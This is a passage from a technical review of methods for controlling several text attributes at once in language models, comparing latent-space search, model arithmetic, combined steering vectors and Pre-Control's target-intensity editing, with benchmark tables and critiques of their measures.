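4. It moves the point to the weighted average of the group averages, then repeats the third step from there.
5. After several rounds it selects the best point, converts it into a prefix and lets GPT-2 write.

For positive business news, this raised the topic score from 41.7% to 91.7% and left sentiment at 87.6%. The search averaged 87.4% over all combinations and attributes, compared with 81.4% for the best earlier method.

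A further test that changed only the number of neighbours supports the explanation. With 5,000 neighbours per attribute, the method amounts to averaging the centres, and the score dropped to 75.5%. With a single neighbour, noise in the data reduced it to 78.8%. The search didn't improve every pair, though, as positive world news scored only 58.0% for topic, slightly below both GeDi and the combined prefixes.

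The fourth step gives each attribute a weight, and a negative weight moves the point away from that attribute. But the weights set the point's position among training sentences, and moving it twice as close to the business group does not necessarily produce text with twice as much business content.

### How much is lost when attributes are combined

*Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) compared many of these methods on one attribute and then on sentiment, topic and non-toxicity together. It reports drops of at least 6.3% for sentiment and 5.1% for topic. These figures are approximate lower limits. The first matches the relative drop for the intersection search, from 92.5 to 86.7, but one method in the same comparison, LatentOps, fell only from 69.4 to 67.6 on topic, which is less than 3%. Other methods lost much more:

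| Method | Sentiment alone | Sentiment combined | Topic alone | Topic combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi (weighted decoding) | 82.3 | 76.1 | 83.2 | 73.8 |
| Mix&Match (energy) | 82.8 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 69.9 |
| Contrastive Prefix (combined prefixes) | 89.5 | 74.4 | 86.7 | 76.9 |
| Intersection search | 92.5 | 86.7 | 90.4 | 84.8 |
| PriorControl (the paper's own method) | 97.1 | 88.0 | 95.9 | 87.4 |

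PriorControl learns a reversible transformation that turns each irregular region into a simple bell-shaped distribution. The point between the centres of two such distributions is much more likely to have both attributes. PriorControl still lost about nine points on each measure. The paper gives the same reason as Gu and colleagues, that attributes usually combine at the sparse edges of their regions. Non-toxicity scores barely fell, because most text with the other attributes is already non-toxic.

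By the same reasoning, requests for specific strengths are probably even harder to meet. A corpus may contain plenty of advice that mentions both family and ambition, but much less that expresses family at strength 4, ambition at 2 and tradition at 1.

### Filling in rare combinations

If the training text has few examples of a combination, a developer can make some. MAGIC, the method in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), makes them as points in the latent space instead of new sentences. It splits each sentence's point into a topic part and a sentiment part. Adding the topic part of a gloomy business story to the sentiment part of a cheerful sports story gives a point for cheerful business news. MAGIC uses such points during training to even out the regions, and during generation to fill in the combination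 the user requested.

On news data with seven negative sentences for every three positive ones in each topic, MAGIC averaged 92.6% across the three attributes, and the next-best method, PriorControl, averaged 86.2%. On balanced data the two were almost equal, at 92.9% and 92.2%, so MAGIC's advantage comes mainly from correcting the imbalance. Without the points added during generation, its score fell to 86.9%, so most of the advantage depended on them.

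The approach uses an extra classifier to label the sentiment of each news sentence, so the classifier's mistakes carry over into the invented points. It also requires the topic and sentiment parts to be separable. Swapping the sentiment part lowered the topic score only slightly for most topics, but for world news the score fell from 90.7% to 74.9% when the sentiment came from business stories. Values that support the same arguments, such as benevolence and universalism, would probably be harder to separate than topic and sentiment.

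### Palette's rule for overlapping attributes

Classifiers aren't the only possible scorers. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) combines whole language models, which can be copies of one model with different prompts. In its linear form, the method adds up the logarithms of their next-token probabilities:

log *P*(*x*) = *λ*₁ log *P*₁(*x*) + *λ*₂ log *P*₂(*x*) + … + constant

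Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying powers, so this is weighted decoding with language models in place of the classifiers.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Palette of Language Models*, object that the sum ignores overlap between attributes. Suppose one model writes formal replies and another writes in a child's tone. The second is also informal, so adding it weakens the formality the user asked for. In the terms used for steering vectors, this is a cross-effect.

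Palette measures overlap as conditional mutual information, which is how much one model's choice of token reveals about the other's once the final token is known. The researchers derived a rule that would make this quantity zero, then simplified it in several approximate steps. In the result, each attribute has a strength *s*, as before, but the software multiplies it by a coefficient that depends on the token:

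*c* = 1 + 1/*p*

Here *p* is the probability that the attribute's own model gives the token. The coefficient is larger for tokens with a low *p*, so the combined system avoids them more strongly. The formula also includes the unmodified model's prediction and a small term for the case where the attribute's model would not output the token.

As *p* approaches zero, *c* grows without limit, so the experiments used a softened version equal to 2 + e^(−*p*). It ranges only from 3 for a nearly impossible token to about 2.37 for a certain one. The overlap correction can therefore change the relative weight of two attributes by at most 27%, far less than the gap between the two classifiers in the "parents" and "career" example.

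In the main test, Llama 2 7B continued film reviews under two conflicting prompts, one for inoffensive text with slightly negative sentiment and one for a very positive tone. Palette's average score for positive sentiment was 0.556, compared with 0.533 for the linear sum. When the sentiments were reversed, Palette led by 1.3 percentage points. Palette thus recovers a little of the sentiment strength lost to the overlap.

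In the same test, changing the weights had little effect. As the researchers raised the ratio of the two strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, Palette's sentiment score went from 0.565 to 0.544, with small rises and falls in between, and the linear sum's score went from 0.543 to 0.534. A large change was unlikely because one prompt asked for only slight negativity, but a user who raised the ratio tenfold would hardly notice the difference. The published results for these runs cover sentiment and fluency but not toxicity, so it is unclear whether toxicity followed its weight. Yang and colleagues also proved that raising an attribute's strength makes its most characteristic token more likely if everything else stays fixed, but the proof doesn't establish how much more likely.

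### Presence and strength

Most tests in this field measure whether each attribute is present. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025) still defines the task as writing sentences with attributes from different categories, such as "joy" and "sport". A classifier then checks for each attribute, so a report that a merger "went well" and one that calls it a triumph can both count as positive business news.

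A method could ignore its weights and still get a perfect score on such a test. High scores therefore don't prove that a weight of 0.6 gives more of an attribute than a weight of 0.3, or that an attribute with a small weight stays weak instead of disappearing. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses the classifier's confidence as a continuous measure of how strongly an attribute comes through, but it picks the settings that maximize average confidence while keeping the text fluent, and those settings are wrong for someone who wants ambition at 2 out of 4.

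Most studies average the scores for separate attributes, which makes it easy to overstate even how often a text has all of them. If 87% of texts have the right sentiment and 85% the right topic, the share with both could be anywhere from 72% to 85%. Ding and colleagues counted a sentence as correct only if it had both. Their method reached 59%, the intersection search 50% and the other methods between 18% and 53%. Different prompts and classifiers may explain some of the gap between these figures and the averages above 80% in other studies.

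Ordinary prompts have also caught up on tests of whether an attribute is present. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ChatGPT averaged 92.5%, practically the same as MAGIC, without MAGIC's special training. The case for building a separate scorer now depends more on controlling how strongly an attribute is expressed, which these tests don't measure.

The PriorControl experiments varied strength only between opposites. An equal mixture of negative and positive sentiment produced text that the classifier scored as 66% negative and 34% positive, and an even result needed a weight of 0.4 on negative sentiment. A developer could correct for this by measuring once how the score changes with the weight. With several attributes, however, that relationship may depend on the weights of the other attributes, and the experiments treated all attributes as equally important.

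Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty in *FreeCtrl*, which uses vectors inside GPT-2 that make particular words more likely. For politics, a weight of 1 had no useful effect and a weight of 5 damaged the text, although 5 worked well for sports. FreeCtrl therefore adjusts the weights as the text is generated. At each token, it measures how closely the text so far matches each attribute's keywords, and it increases the weight the further this score is below a threshold. With several attributes, only the one with the largest weight acts on a given token, so the attributes alternate. The method averaged 93.4% on the standard test of sentiment, topic and non-toxicity.

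In principle, a separate threshold for each attribute could represent its requested strength. But FreeCtrl sets an attribute's weight to zero when its score passes the threshold and never pushes the attribute down, so it could not correct advice that already contained too much ambition.

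## Adding several steering vectors inside the model

Steering vectors act earlier than attribute scorers, by changing the hidden states from which the model computes next-token probabilities. A developer using several vectors has to decide where to add each one, how strongly to apply it at each token, whether to sum the vectors or combine them another way, and whether to train the combination. The simplest approach is to merge the vectors into one and add it at a single layer with a constant coefficient.

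### The disputed record of plain addition

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) reports an early test of adding several steering vectors. It used Llama 2 7B Chat and five behaviours: myopia (preferring rewards now to larger ones later), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. The model answered questions with two options, and its score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour. When each vector was used alone, four of the five could raise or lower the score, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

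The researchers then merged the five vectors in eight ways. They took the sum or the mean, with or without the coefficients that had worked best for each vector alone, and either added or subtracted the result. They called merging "largely unsuccessful". Only myopia still shifted substantially in the intended direction. Wealth seeking barely changed with any merged vector, and opposition to immigration tended to fall when the vector was meant to raise it. Some merged vectors made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

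Putting each of the five vectors in its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. The effects on myopia and wealth seeking were about as large as with single vectors. Effects on the other two steerable behaviours were smaller and less stable, and small coefficients moved agreeableness the wrong way. All five vectors shared one coefficient, so the experiment did not test whether a user could have a lot of one behaviour and a little of another.

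*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* argues that adding vectors has worked poorly mainly because researchers haven't chosen the layer and strength separately for each concept. It tests each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, then combines the vectors at their best settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, this put the output language vector at layer 6 with a coefficient of 4, and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with a coefficient of 6. The choice of layer matters, because language vectors scored close to zero at the last of the four layers at every strength.

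The results for language and conciseness only partly support the argument. Both vectors had an effect when combined, but the combination generally scored below a prompt asking for a brief answer in the target language. Results also varied between languages. A slight overlap between the two vectors in later layers may be responsible, according to the study. The conciseness score rises as the answer gets shorter, so there was no target length. One example presented as a success is a single line of ungrammatical German in response to a question about vaccines.

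Addition did less well in a larger test. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) combined nine output languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as formal, informal, funny and serious, on nine models. They chose the constant strength that worked best for each vector alone and used it at every layer. Plain addition averaged 49.6 out of 100 over the 126 combinations, compared with 72.4 for prompts. The study did not choose a separate layer for each concept, so it doesn't refute the argument for doing so. But together the studies suggest that addition works for some combinations after a careful search and is unreliable without one.

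### Choosing the layer again at each token

A search for the best layer assumes that the same layer stays best throughout a text. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, checked this by running Llama-3.1-8B without steering and comparing its hidden states with two steering vectors at every layer and token. In their example, the two vectors matched the hidden states best at different depths, and one vector's best match moved from deeper layers to earlier ones over the course of the text.

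Their method therefore assigns each vector to a layer again at every token:

1. At each layer, the software computes the cosine between the hidden state and each vector, averaged over the last 32 tokens.
2. It subtracts the running average for that layer and vector, since some cosines are always higher than others.
3. It then subtracts the average result for the other vectors at the same layer, which gives a margin.
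4. Each vector goes to the free layer where its margin is largest, with the largest margins settled first.

The researchers compared this with merging the vectors and with keeping each vector at its own fixed layer. Their method had the strongest effect in 21 of 28 comparisons and was significantly better than both alternatives in 15 of them.

They measured the effect as a slope, the average rise in the judged score per unit of the coefficient. A steep slope means the control is powerful, but it doesn't show which coefficient gives a score of 2 out of 4, especially if the true relation is a curve. All the vectors shared one coefficient here too.

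### Strengths calculated for each input

The strength can also depend on the text. A constant coefficient pushes equally hard whether or not the concept is already present. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, calculate the coefficient instead. They train a classifier for each concept that estimates from a hidden state *h* how likely the output is to contain the concept:

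*P*(concept) = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the steering vector is *w* scaled to length 1. The software then finds the smallest coefficient that brings the probability up to a chosen level *p*:

*α* = [logit(*p*) − *b* − *w* · *h*] / ‖*w*‖

The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid. If the probability is already high enough, the coefficient is zero.

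For several concepts, the software looks for the set of coefficients with the smallest total size that meets every condition, which takes overlap between the vectors into account. In a hypothetical example, two vectors have a cosine of −0.5, each *w* has length 1, and both probabilities start at 50%. The developer wants 88% for the first concept and 73% for the second, which requires logits of 2 and 1.

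| Coefficients | First logit | Second logit | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated separately: 2 and 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 82% and 50% |
| Calculated together: 3.33 and 2.67 | 3.33 − 1.33 = 2 | 2.67 − 1.67 = 1 | 88% and 73% |

Separate calculation leaves the second concept exactly where it started. The joint calculation fixes this, at the cost of a much larger total push.

However, as with the classifiers used in decoding, the probabilities measure confidence that a concept is present, not its intensity. A concept the developer wants to add also has a minimum but no maximum.

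### Gates and vectors trained together in MAT-Steer

MAT-Steer learns the vectors as well as their strengths. The method comes from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*. Each concept *t* has a vector *θₜ* and a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the vector to add at a given token:

*Gₜ*(*h*) = sigmoid(*wₜ* · *h* + *bₜ*)

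*h*′ = *h* + Σₜ *Gₜ*(*h*)*θₜ*

The software then scales *h*′ back to the original length of *h*. For the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for reducing bias should be nearly open at "harmed" and nearly closed at "the".

Training uses hidden states from desirable and undesirable examples of each concept, and minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

- A matching term measures how far the steered undesirable states are from the desirable ones. It compares the two whole distributions, so the examples don't have to come in pairs.
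- A preservation term, Σ *Gₜ*(*h*)² over the desirable examples, discourages changes to states that are already good.
- A sparsity term, Σ |*Gₜ*(*h*)| over the undesirable examples, keeps most gates closed at any one token.
- An orthogonality term adds up the squared cosines between the vectors, which pushes them towards right angles.

The orthogonality term reduces cross-effects, but it may not suit values that share part of their meaning. Caring for one's family and caring for all people both involve concern for others. If their vectors must be at right angles, at least one of them has to lose some of that shared meaning.

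In the main test of generated text, a judge model scored answers from Llama-3.1-8B for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer with the higher average won. MAT-Steer won 67.6% of comparisons against prompting with examples and 55.8% against the best competing steering method. This average can rise while one quality falls, and it also rises when an answer is longer or more complex, whether or not anyone wanted that.

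The gates don't take a user's weights as input. They depend on what counted as undesirable in the training examples, so reducing a concept slightly on request would need a further control. The method can also be hard to train. When Gurgurov and colleagues tried to reproduce it for their own combinations, the second concept often had little visible effect, although they don't take this as proof that the method fails in general.

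### Following a classifier's gradient in K-Steering

K-Steering has no stored vectors. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train one small neural network that reads a hidden state and gives a score for every concept. To steer, the software computes a loss:

*L*(*h*) = (average score of the concepts to avoid) − (average score of the concepts to raise)

The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the software moves the hidden state the opposite way:

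*h*′ = *h* − *α*∇*L*(*h*)

Because the network is nonlinear, the gradient's direction depends on the current hidden state *h*. The best way to make a formal text funnier can therefore differ from the best way to do so for a casual one. If the scores were linear in *h*, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would amount to adding an average of fixed vectors. The software can also take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

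A single coefficient *α* scales the whole combination. The researchers used a 12-round search to find the largest coefficient that kept the steered text's coherence above a threshold, with a judge model rating coherence from 0 to 100. This shows how far a method can push a concept, but not whether it can produce a chosen level, such as ambition at 2 out of 4. The loss doesn't include a target level either.

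On three models with three to seven billion parameters, K-Steering beat averaged steering vectors for one, two and three concepts, as measured by a second classifier applied to hidden states in the model's last layer. The researchers also used a judge model to evaluate the output text for combinations where this classifier found the largest differences between the two methods. The judge's results matched the classifier's in only 10 of 15 cases.

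### One rotation in a shared subspace with ORBIT

ORBIT, the rotation method by Ghasemi and colleagues, uses the usual difference-of-means vectors but doesn't add them up. For each concept, it builds a plane from the concept's vector and the main direction of the remaining differences between the example pairs. It then merges the planes into one shared subspace, a small set of directions that contains them all. The method needs no training, so a developer can change the set of concepts at any time.

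At each token, the software does the following, where *bₖ* is the vector for concept *k*, scaled to length 1:

1. It measures how far the hidden state already points towards each concept: *sₖ* = *h* · *bₖ*.
2. It sets a gate for each concept: *gₖ* = max(0, −*sₖ*). The gate is zero if the state already leans towards the concept, and otherwise grows with the distance on the wrong side.
3. It combines the vectors into one target direction of length 1: *t* = Σ *gₖbₖ* / ‖Σ *gₖbₖ*‖.
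4. It splits the hidden state into a part *p* inside the shared subspace and a remainder *q* at right angles to it.
5. It turns *p* to point along *t* without changing its length: *h*′ = ‖*p*‖*t* + *q*.

The rotation doesn't change the length of the hidden state, so the software can apply it at every layer without the pushes building up. But a rotation can only redirect what is already in the subspace, so an optional last step adds a small extra push for concepts that start out weak.

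The gates make the method adaptive, but they also determine the mixture of concepts. Suppose two vectors are at right angles, a hidden state has *s*₁ = −3 and *s*₂ = −1, and the rest of *p* is zero. The gates are then 3 and 1, and after the rotation the state has +3 along the first vector and +1 along the second. A user who wanted mostly the second concept would get this same result. If the state already leans slightly towards a concept, the gate for that concept is closed, however much of it the user wanted.

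Ghasemi and colleagues write that ORBIT's target direction emphasizes the most misaligned concepts "rather than enforcing fixed global weights". ORBIT therefore tries to balance the requested concepts and has no setting for their relative strengths, although a user can suppress a concept by reversing its sign.

Its main measure reflects this aim. The geometric gain starts from Δₖ, the change in the judged score of concept *k* compared with the unsteered model. For *K* concepts, the size of the gain is the geometric mean of the changes, ignoring their signs:

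*M* = (|Δ₁| × |Δ₂| × … × |Δ*ₖ*|)^(1/*K*)

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to each change to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The gain is +*M* if every concept improved and −*M* otherwise. Changes of +4 and +1 give a gain of 2. Changes of +2.5 and +2.5 have the same total but give a gain of 2.5. Changes of +4 and −1 give a gain of −2.

The measure is harder to interpret when gains are negative. If two concepts each change by −1, the score is −1. That is better than the −2 for changes of +4 and −1, even though both concepts fell. The measure also counts any fall as a failure, even when the user wanted less of a concept.

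The next table gives the results for conversational tones on Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over all combinations of five tones: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. The judge scored each requested tone from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Tones at once | Measure | Unsteered | Addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Tone score | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| | Geometric gain | – | +2.52 | +1.24 | +2.76 |
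| | Coherence | 90.4 | 87.7 | 83.6 | 87.8 |
| Two | Tone score | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| | Geometric gain | – | +0.44 | −0.12 | +0.81 |
| | Coherence | 90.8 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Three | Tone score | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| | Geometric gain | – | −0.13 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| | Coherence | 90.9 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 88.0 |

ORBIT has the highest gain in each case, but with three tones its gain is practically zero. The average tone score still rose by 0.57, so an average can hide a tone that didn't improve. On a second benchmark, with two personality traits at once, ORBIT raised 57% of the requested traits on the same model, compared with 17% for K-Steering.

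These figures should be treated with caution because of two oddities. For a single tone, the geometric gain should equal the ordinary rise in score, but the table gives a gain of 2.76 and a rise of 2.31, so the researchers probably averaged the two measures differently. The unsteered model's score also climbs from 3.80 to 5.22 as the number of tones grows, even though every tone appears equally often in each set of combinations. The judge seems to have scored more generously when several tones were involved, which leaves less room for a method to improve on the unsteered model.

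ORBIT's lead over addition also disappeared in the larger comparison by Gurgurov and colleagues, where it averaged 48.2 and addition 49.6.

### What training the combination adds

Gurgurov and colleagues had the best results with a compromise between fixed vectors and full training, in which they keep difference-of-means vectors fixed and train only the gates. Each concept has one gate at every layer. The gate is a linear function of the hidden state, *α* = *w* · *h* + *b*, so it can be negative or positive. The researchers first train the gates for each concept alone, then train all the gates again with every vector switched on, using example texts that show every requested concept.

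| Method | Average score, language plus one behaviour |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first held fixed | 78.3 |
| Prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Plain addition | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

The gap between 64.8 and 82.5 is the most informative result here, because both methods use the same vectors and the same kind of gate. A gate trained alone learns from hidden states that no other vector has changed, but is then used on states that another vector has already changed. Training the gates together removes this mismatch. After joint training, the two gates in a combination were more often active at the same time and more often had opposite signs, so one vector was sometimes subtracted while the other was added.

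The winning method's developers ran the comparison themselves, and every combination included an output language, which is easier to recognize than a value. The score also measures whether the concepts are present, not whether they reach a requested level. Since the gates learn to imitate example texts, examples with family at 4 and ambition at 2 might teach them that mixture, but each new target would need its own examples and training.

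Steering vectors can also be derived from fine-tuning. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) train a small change to the model's weights for each of three styles: heavy use of analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They then calculate how the hidden state at one layer begins to shift as each weight change is gradually switched on. They average this shift over many prompts to get a steering vector for each style, and these vectors can be added in the usual way.

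Across three models and all combinations of the styles, the requested style appeared in 46.4% of outputs with these vectors, 27.4% with ordinary difference-of-means vectors, and 79.9% when the weight changes were combined directly. The comparison favours the weight changes because they acted at every layer and the vectors at only one, but the gap is large enough to make fine-tuning attractive to anyone with access to the weights. The tests only switched each style fully on or off, although both methods accept strengths in between.

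### Moving the priority between two values

Sometimes a person only wants to set which of two conflicting values takes priority, without specifying exact intensities. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied such conflicts among ten values, including honesty, privacy, helpfulness and autonomy. In one request, a user wants to publish a friend's breakup story in a newsletter and says the friend has agreed. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values. The margin is the difference between the two scores, so a margin of +40 for privacy over autonomy means privacy scored 40 points higher.

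Their method gives each value *i* a number *λᵢ*, called its loading, on an axis *u* that all the values share. It predicts the margin between two values from the difference in their loadings:

predicted margin of *i* over *j* ∝ (*λᵢ* − *λⱼ*)(*u* · *h*)

This lets researchers work out a steering direction for two values without any examples of a conflict between them. If they know how honesty and privacy each relate to other values, they can infer which way to steer the model when the two conflict.

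To steer, the software sets the hidden state's position on the axis to a fixed level *α*:

*h*′ = *h* + (*α* − *u* · *h*)*u*

Ordinary addition moves every hidden state by the same amount, whereas this method leaves a state in place if it is already at the right level and moves it back if it is past that level. Controlling values at requested strengths requires this property, but a fixed position on an axis inside the model doesn't guarantee a fixed margin in the text.

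Che and Wu tested eight pairs of values on Qwen2.5-7B, at one layer. Moving from a negative level to the matching positive one changed the margin by an average of 42.8 points with directions inferred from other pairs, 59.0 with directions fitted to the pair itself, and 3.2 with random directions. All eight pairs moved the intended way. In a related test with fitted directions, the change ranged from 14.9 points for honesty against wellbeing to 85.7 for privacy against autonomy.

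This is good evidence that steering can shift a priority, but the shared axis makes it hard to shift one priority alone. When the researchers steered one pair of values with a direction fitted to another pair, the margin changed by more than 10 points in 86% of 90 comparisons. The axis mostly separates protective values such as privacy and harmlessness from helpfulness and autonomy, so steering towards privacy over autonomy will tend to favour harmlessness over helpfulness too. Che and Wu leave conflicts among more than two values for later work.

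A margin also doesn't determine how strongly each value is expressed. Scores of 90 and 50 give the same margin as scores of 45 and 5. In the advice on the job abroad, steering toward family over ambition could make the advice favor family without bringing either value to its requested strength.

### The cost in coherence, and help from a prompt

Stronger steering usually makes the text worse. In Che and Wu's study, coherence fell from 91 out of 100 without steering to 85 with the inferred directions at the positive level. Combining vectors can damage the model's knowledge more than using one. Gurgurov and colleagues gave two Llama models multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant vector and 41.6% with two. With jointly trained gates for two concepts it was 63.9%.

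A coherence score can miss a more serious problem, invented facts. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen models as they summarized conversations, news and scientific papers, and found that the text broke down in two stages. At high strengths, the models began to invent facts that suited the steering direction, such as happy events that weren't in the source. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the concept. Steering sentiment produced more invented facts than steering reading difficulty, and larger models withstood stronger steering.

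Values are probably closer to sentiment in this respect, because they affect a text's content as well as its style. Advice steered strongly towards family might mention an ailing father the user doesn't have. Such advice could read well and score high for both coherence and family.

One remedy is to skip tokens that don't need steering. Braun and colleagues tried adding the vector only when the hidden state was less aligned with the concept than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the control.

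Steering worked better when combined with a prompt, and the combination had a larger effect than either method alone. Prompts alone hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but they gave weaker control than steering on small models and about equal control on large ones. With Gemma 3 12B, a matching prompt and a steering strength of 0.5 moved the average sentiment about halfway to the end of its scale, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At the same high strength, adding a prompt made the damage to quality worse, so the benefit comes from being able to use a lower steering strength.

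Braun and colleagues steered one property at a time. To control several values, a developer could state all the target levels in the prompt, then add a steering vector only for the value that is still furthest from its target. This would keep the total steering small, but the developer would still have to measure how the vector affects the other values.

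## Steering to a numerical target and correcting the error

Most methods that act inside the model push a concept up or down with no built-in stopping point, but ambition in the advice on the job abroad should stop at 2 out of 4. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents Pre-Control, a method whose objective is to bring each score to a requested number instead of making it as large as possible.

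### An objective with a stopping point

Training on several rewards usually looks for the response with the largest weighted sum of scores. Pre-Control minimizes this quantity instead:

Σᵢ *wᵢ* (*Rᵢ*(*y*) − *τᵢ*)²

Here *Rᵢ*(*y*) is the score of response *y* for concept *i*, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and *τᵢ* is the requested level. The square makes an excess count as much as an equal shortfall.

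The weight *wᵢ* sets how much a miss on concept *i* matters. It is not a preference weight, so a person who wants little tradition gives tradition a low *τ*, not a low *w*. In the job request, the targets of 4, 2 and 1 out of 4 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and all three weights can be equal. The weights affect which response is best only if no response can meet every target, in which case they determine which targets the best response misses.

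When the four drafts of feedback on a novel are measured against targets of 6 for kindness and 4 for candour, with equal weights, the draft that scores 6 and 4 has an error of 0. The draft that scores 7 and 8 has the largest error, 1² + 4² = 17, although it had the highest weighted reward.

### How Pre-Control edits the hidden state

A reward model scores finished text, but steering has to happen while the language model is still writing. Pre-Control therefore trains a value function, a small neural network that predicts the finished response's scores from the hidden state at the last layer.

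To train it, the researchers had the language model write one response to each prompt, and a public reward model called ArmoRM scored the results. This gives a score for each complete response but none for the hundreds of unfinished texts along the way. Finishing every partial text many times and averaging the scores would be expensive. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by training each prediction partly on later predictions for the same text. For token *t* in a text of *T* tokens, the value function learns to predict:

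*Gₜ* = (1 − *λ*) Σₙ *λ*ⁿ⁻¹ *V*(*hₜ*₊ₙ) + *λ*ᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ *r*

The sum runs from *n* = 1 to *T* − *t* − 1, *V*(*h*) is the value function's prediction, and *r* is the final score. The researchers set *λ* to 0.9. If the next two predictions are 0.5 and 0.6 and the final score is 0.8, the training target is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.8 ≈ 0.75. A hundred tokens before the end, the final score has a weight of 0.00003, so the prediction there is trained almost entirely on the predictions that follow it. As training continues, the estimates become accurate near the end of the text first, then at earlier tokens.

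When the model writes a new response, the software does the following at each token:

1. The value function predicts the final score for every concept.
2. The software computes the weighted squared error between the predictions and the targets.
3. It moves the hidden state a small step in the direction that lowers this error fastest.
4. It repeats these steps until the predictions are close to the targets or stop improving, and the model then chooses its next token.

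Written out, the third step is:

*h* ← *h* − 2*α* Σᵢ *wᵢ* (*Vᵢ*(*h*) − *τᵢ*) ∇*Vᵢ*(*h*)

As in K-Steering, the gradient ∇*Vᵢ*(*h*) acts as a steering vector for concept *i*, and the error in brackets sets its coefficient. Suppose the predictions for the job advice are 0.9 for family, 0.7 for ambition and 0.25 for tradition. The coefficients are then in the ratio +0.1 to −0.2 to 0. The step raises family, lowers ambition with a coefficient twice as large, and does not steer tradition directly. If lowering ambition changes the prediction for tradition, the next step corrects that too.

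The correction relies on the value function's prediction, so the finished text can miss the target even when the score predicted from the hidden state matches it. This can happen because the value function is wrong or because the rest of the response develops differently than predicted.

### Exact matches on five attributes

The researchers tested Pre-Control on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. The HelpSteer2 dataset has general questions, with scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The Code-UltraFeedback dataset has programming tasks, with scores for efficiency, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability. All scores run from 0 to 4. The researchers left out responses that already matched the target without steering, and counted a success only if a steered response matched all five target scores exactly.

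In the table, distance is the sum of the five absolute misses, averaged over responses.

| Target | Model | Prompt: success | Best other steering method: success | Pre-Control: success | Distance, unsteered → Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | Llama | 5.39% | 5.39% | 7.96% | 2.19 → 2.16 |
| | Phi | 5.23% | 5.70% | 8.31% | 2.46 → 2.41 |
| General 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | Llama | 2.47% | 5.84% | 6.60% | 2.76 → 2.63 |
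| | Phi | 5.18% | 8.73% | 9.11% | 2.76 → 2.46 |
| Code 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Llama | 6.80% | 13.63% | 17.46% | 2.29 → 2.08 |
| | Phi | 9.46% | 18.92% | 26.16% | 1.57 → 1.42 |
| Code 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Llama | 6.06% | 16.67% | 30.68% | 2.95 → 1.95 |
| | Phi | 2.15% | 8.38% | 22.34% | 3.65 → 2.80 |

Pre-Control has the highest success rate in every row, but at least two thirds of its responses still miss the target. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for Phi on the code targets, 24.12% and 24.83%, but the ranking is the same.

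Matching all five numbers exactly is hard. If each attribute had the same independent chance of matching, a success rate of 8% would correspond to a chance of about 60% per attribute, and 30.7% to about 79%. A low success rate is therefore compatible with many near misses, so the distance column is important.

For the first target, the average distance barely improved. Llama's success rate was 7.96%, compared with 5.39% for prompting, which is about a dozen more responses out of some 430. Every response in the test had missed by at least one point in total. If the distance uses the same whole-number scores, moving 8% of them onto the target should lower the average by at least 0.08. It fell by only 0.03, so the other responses must have ended up slightly further away on average. The code target of 2 on everything gives much better evidence of control, because Llama's average distance fell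 by a full point.

Reaching that target may also take little more than making the whole answer better or worse, since all five scores move to the same level, whereas a mixed target requires the attributes to move separately. On code targets with mixed levels, such as 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, Pre-Control succeeded only 2.7% to 2.8% of the time. On two less common targets for general questions, it succeeded 1.8% and 2.2% of the time. Mixed levels are also rarer in the models' ordinary output, so the results don't show whether the difficulty comes from that rarity or from having to move the attributes separately. In either case, a request like 4, 2 and 1 is likely to be hard to meet.

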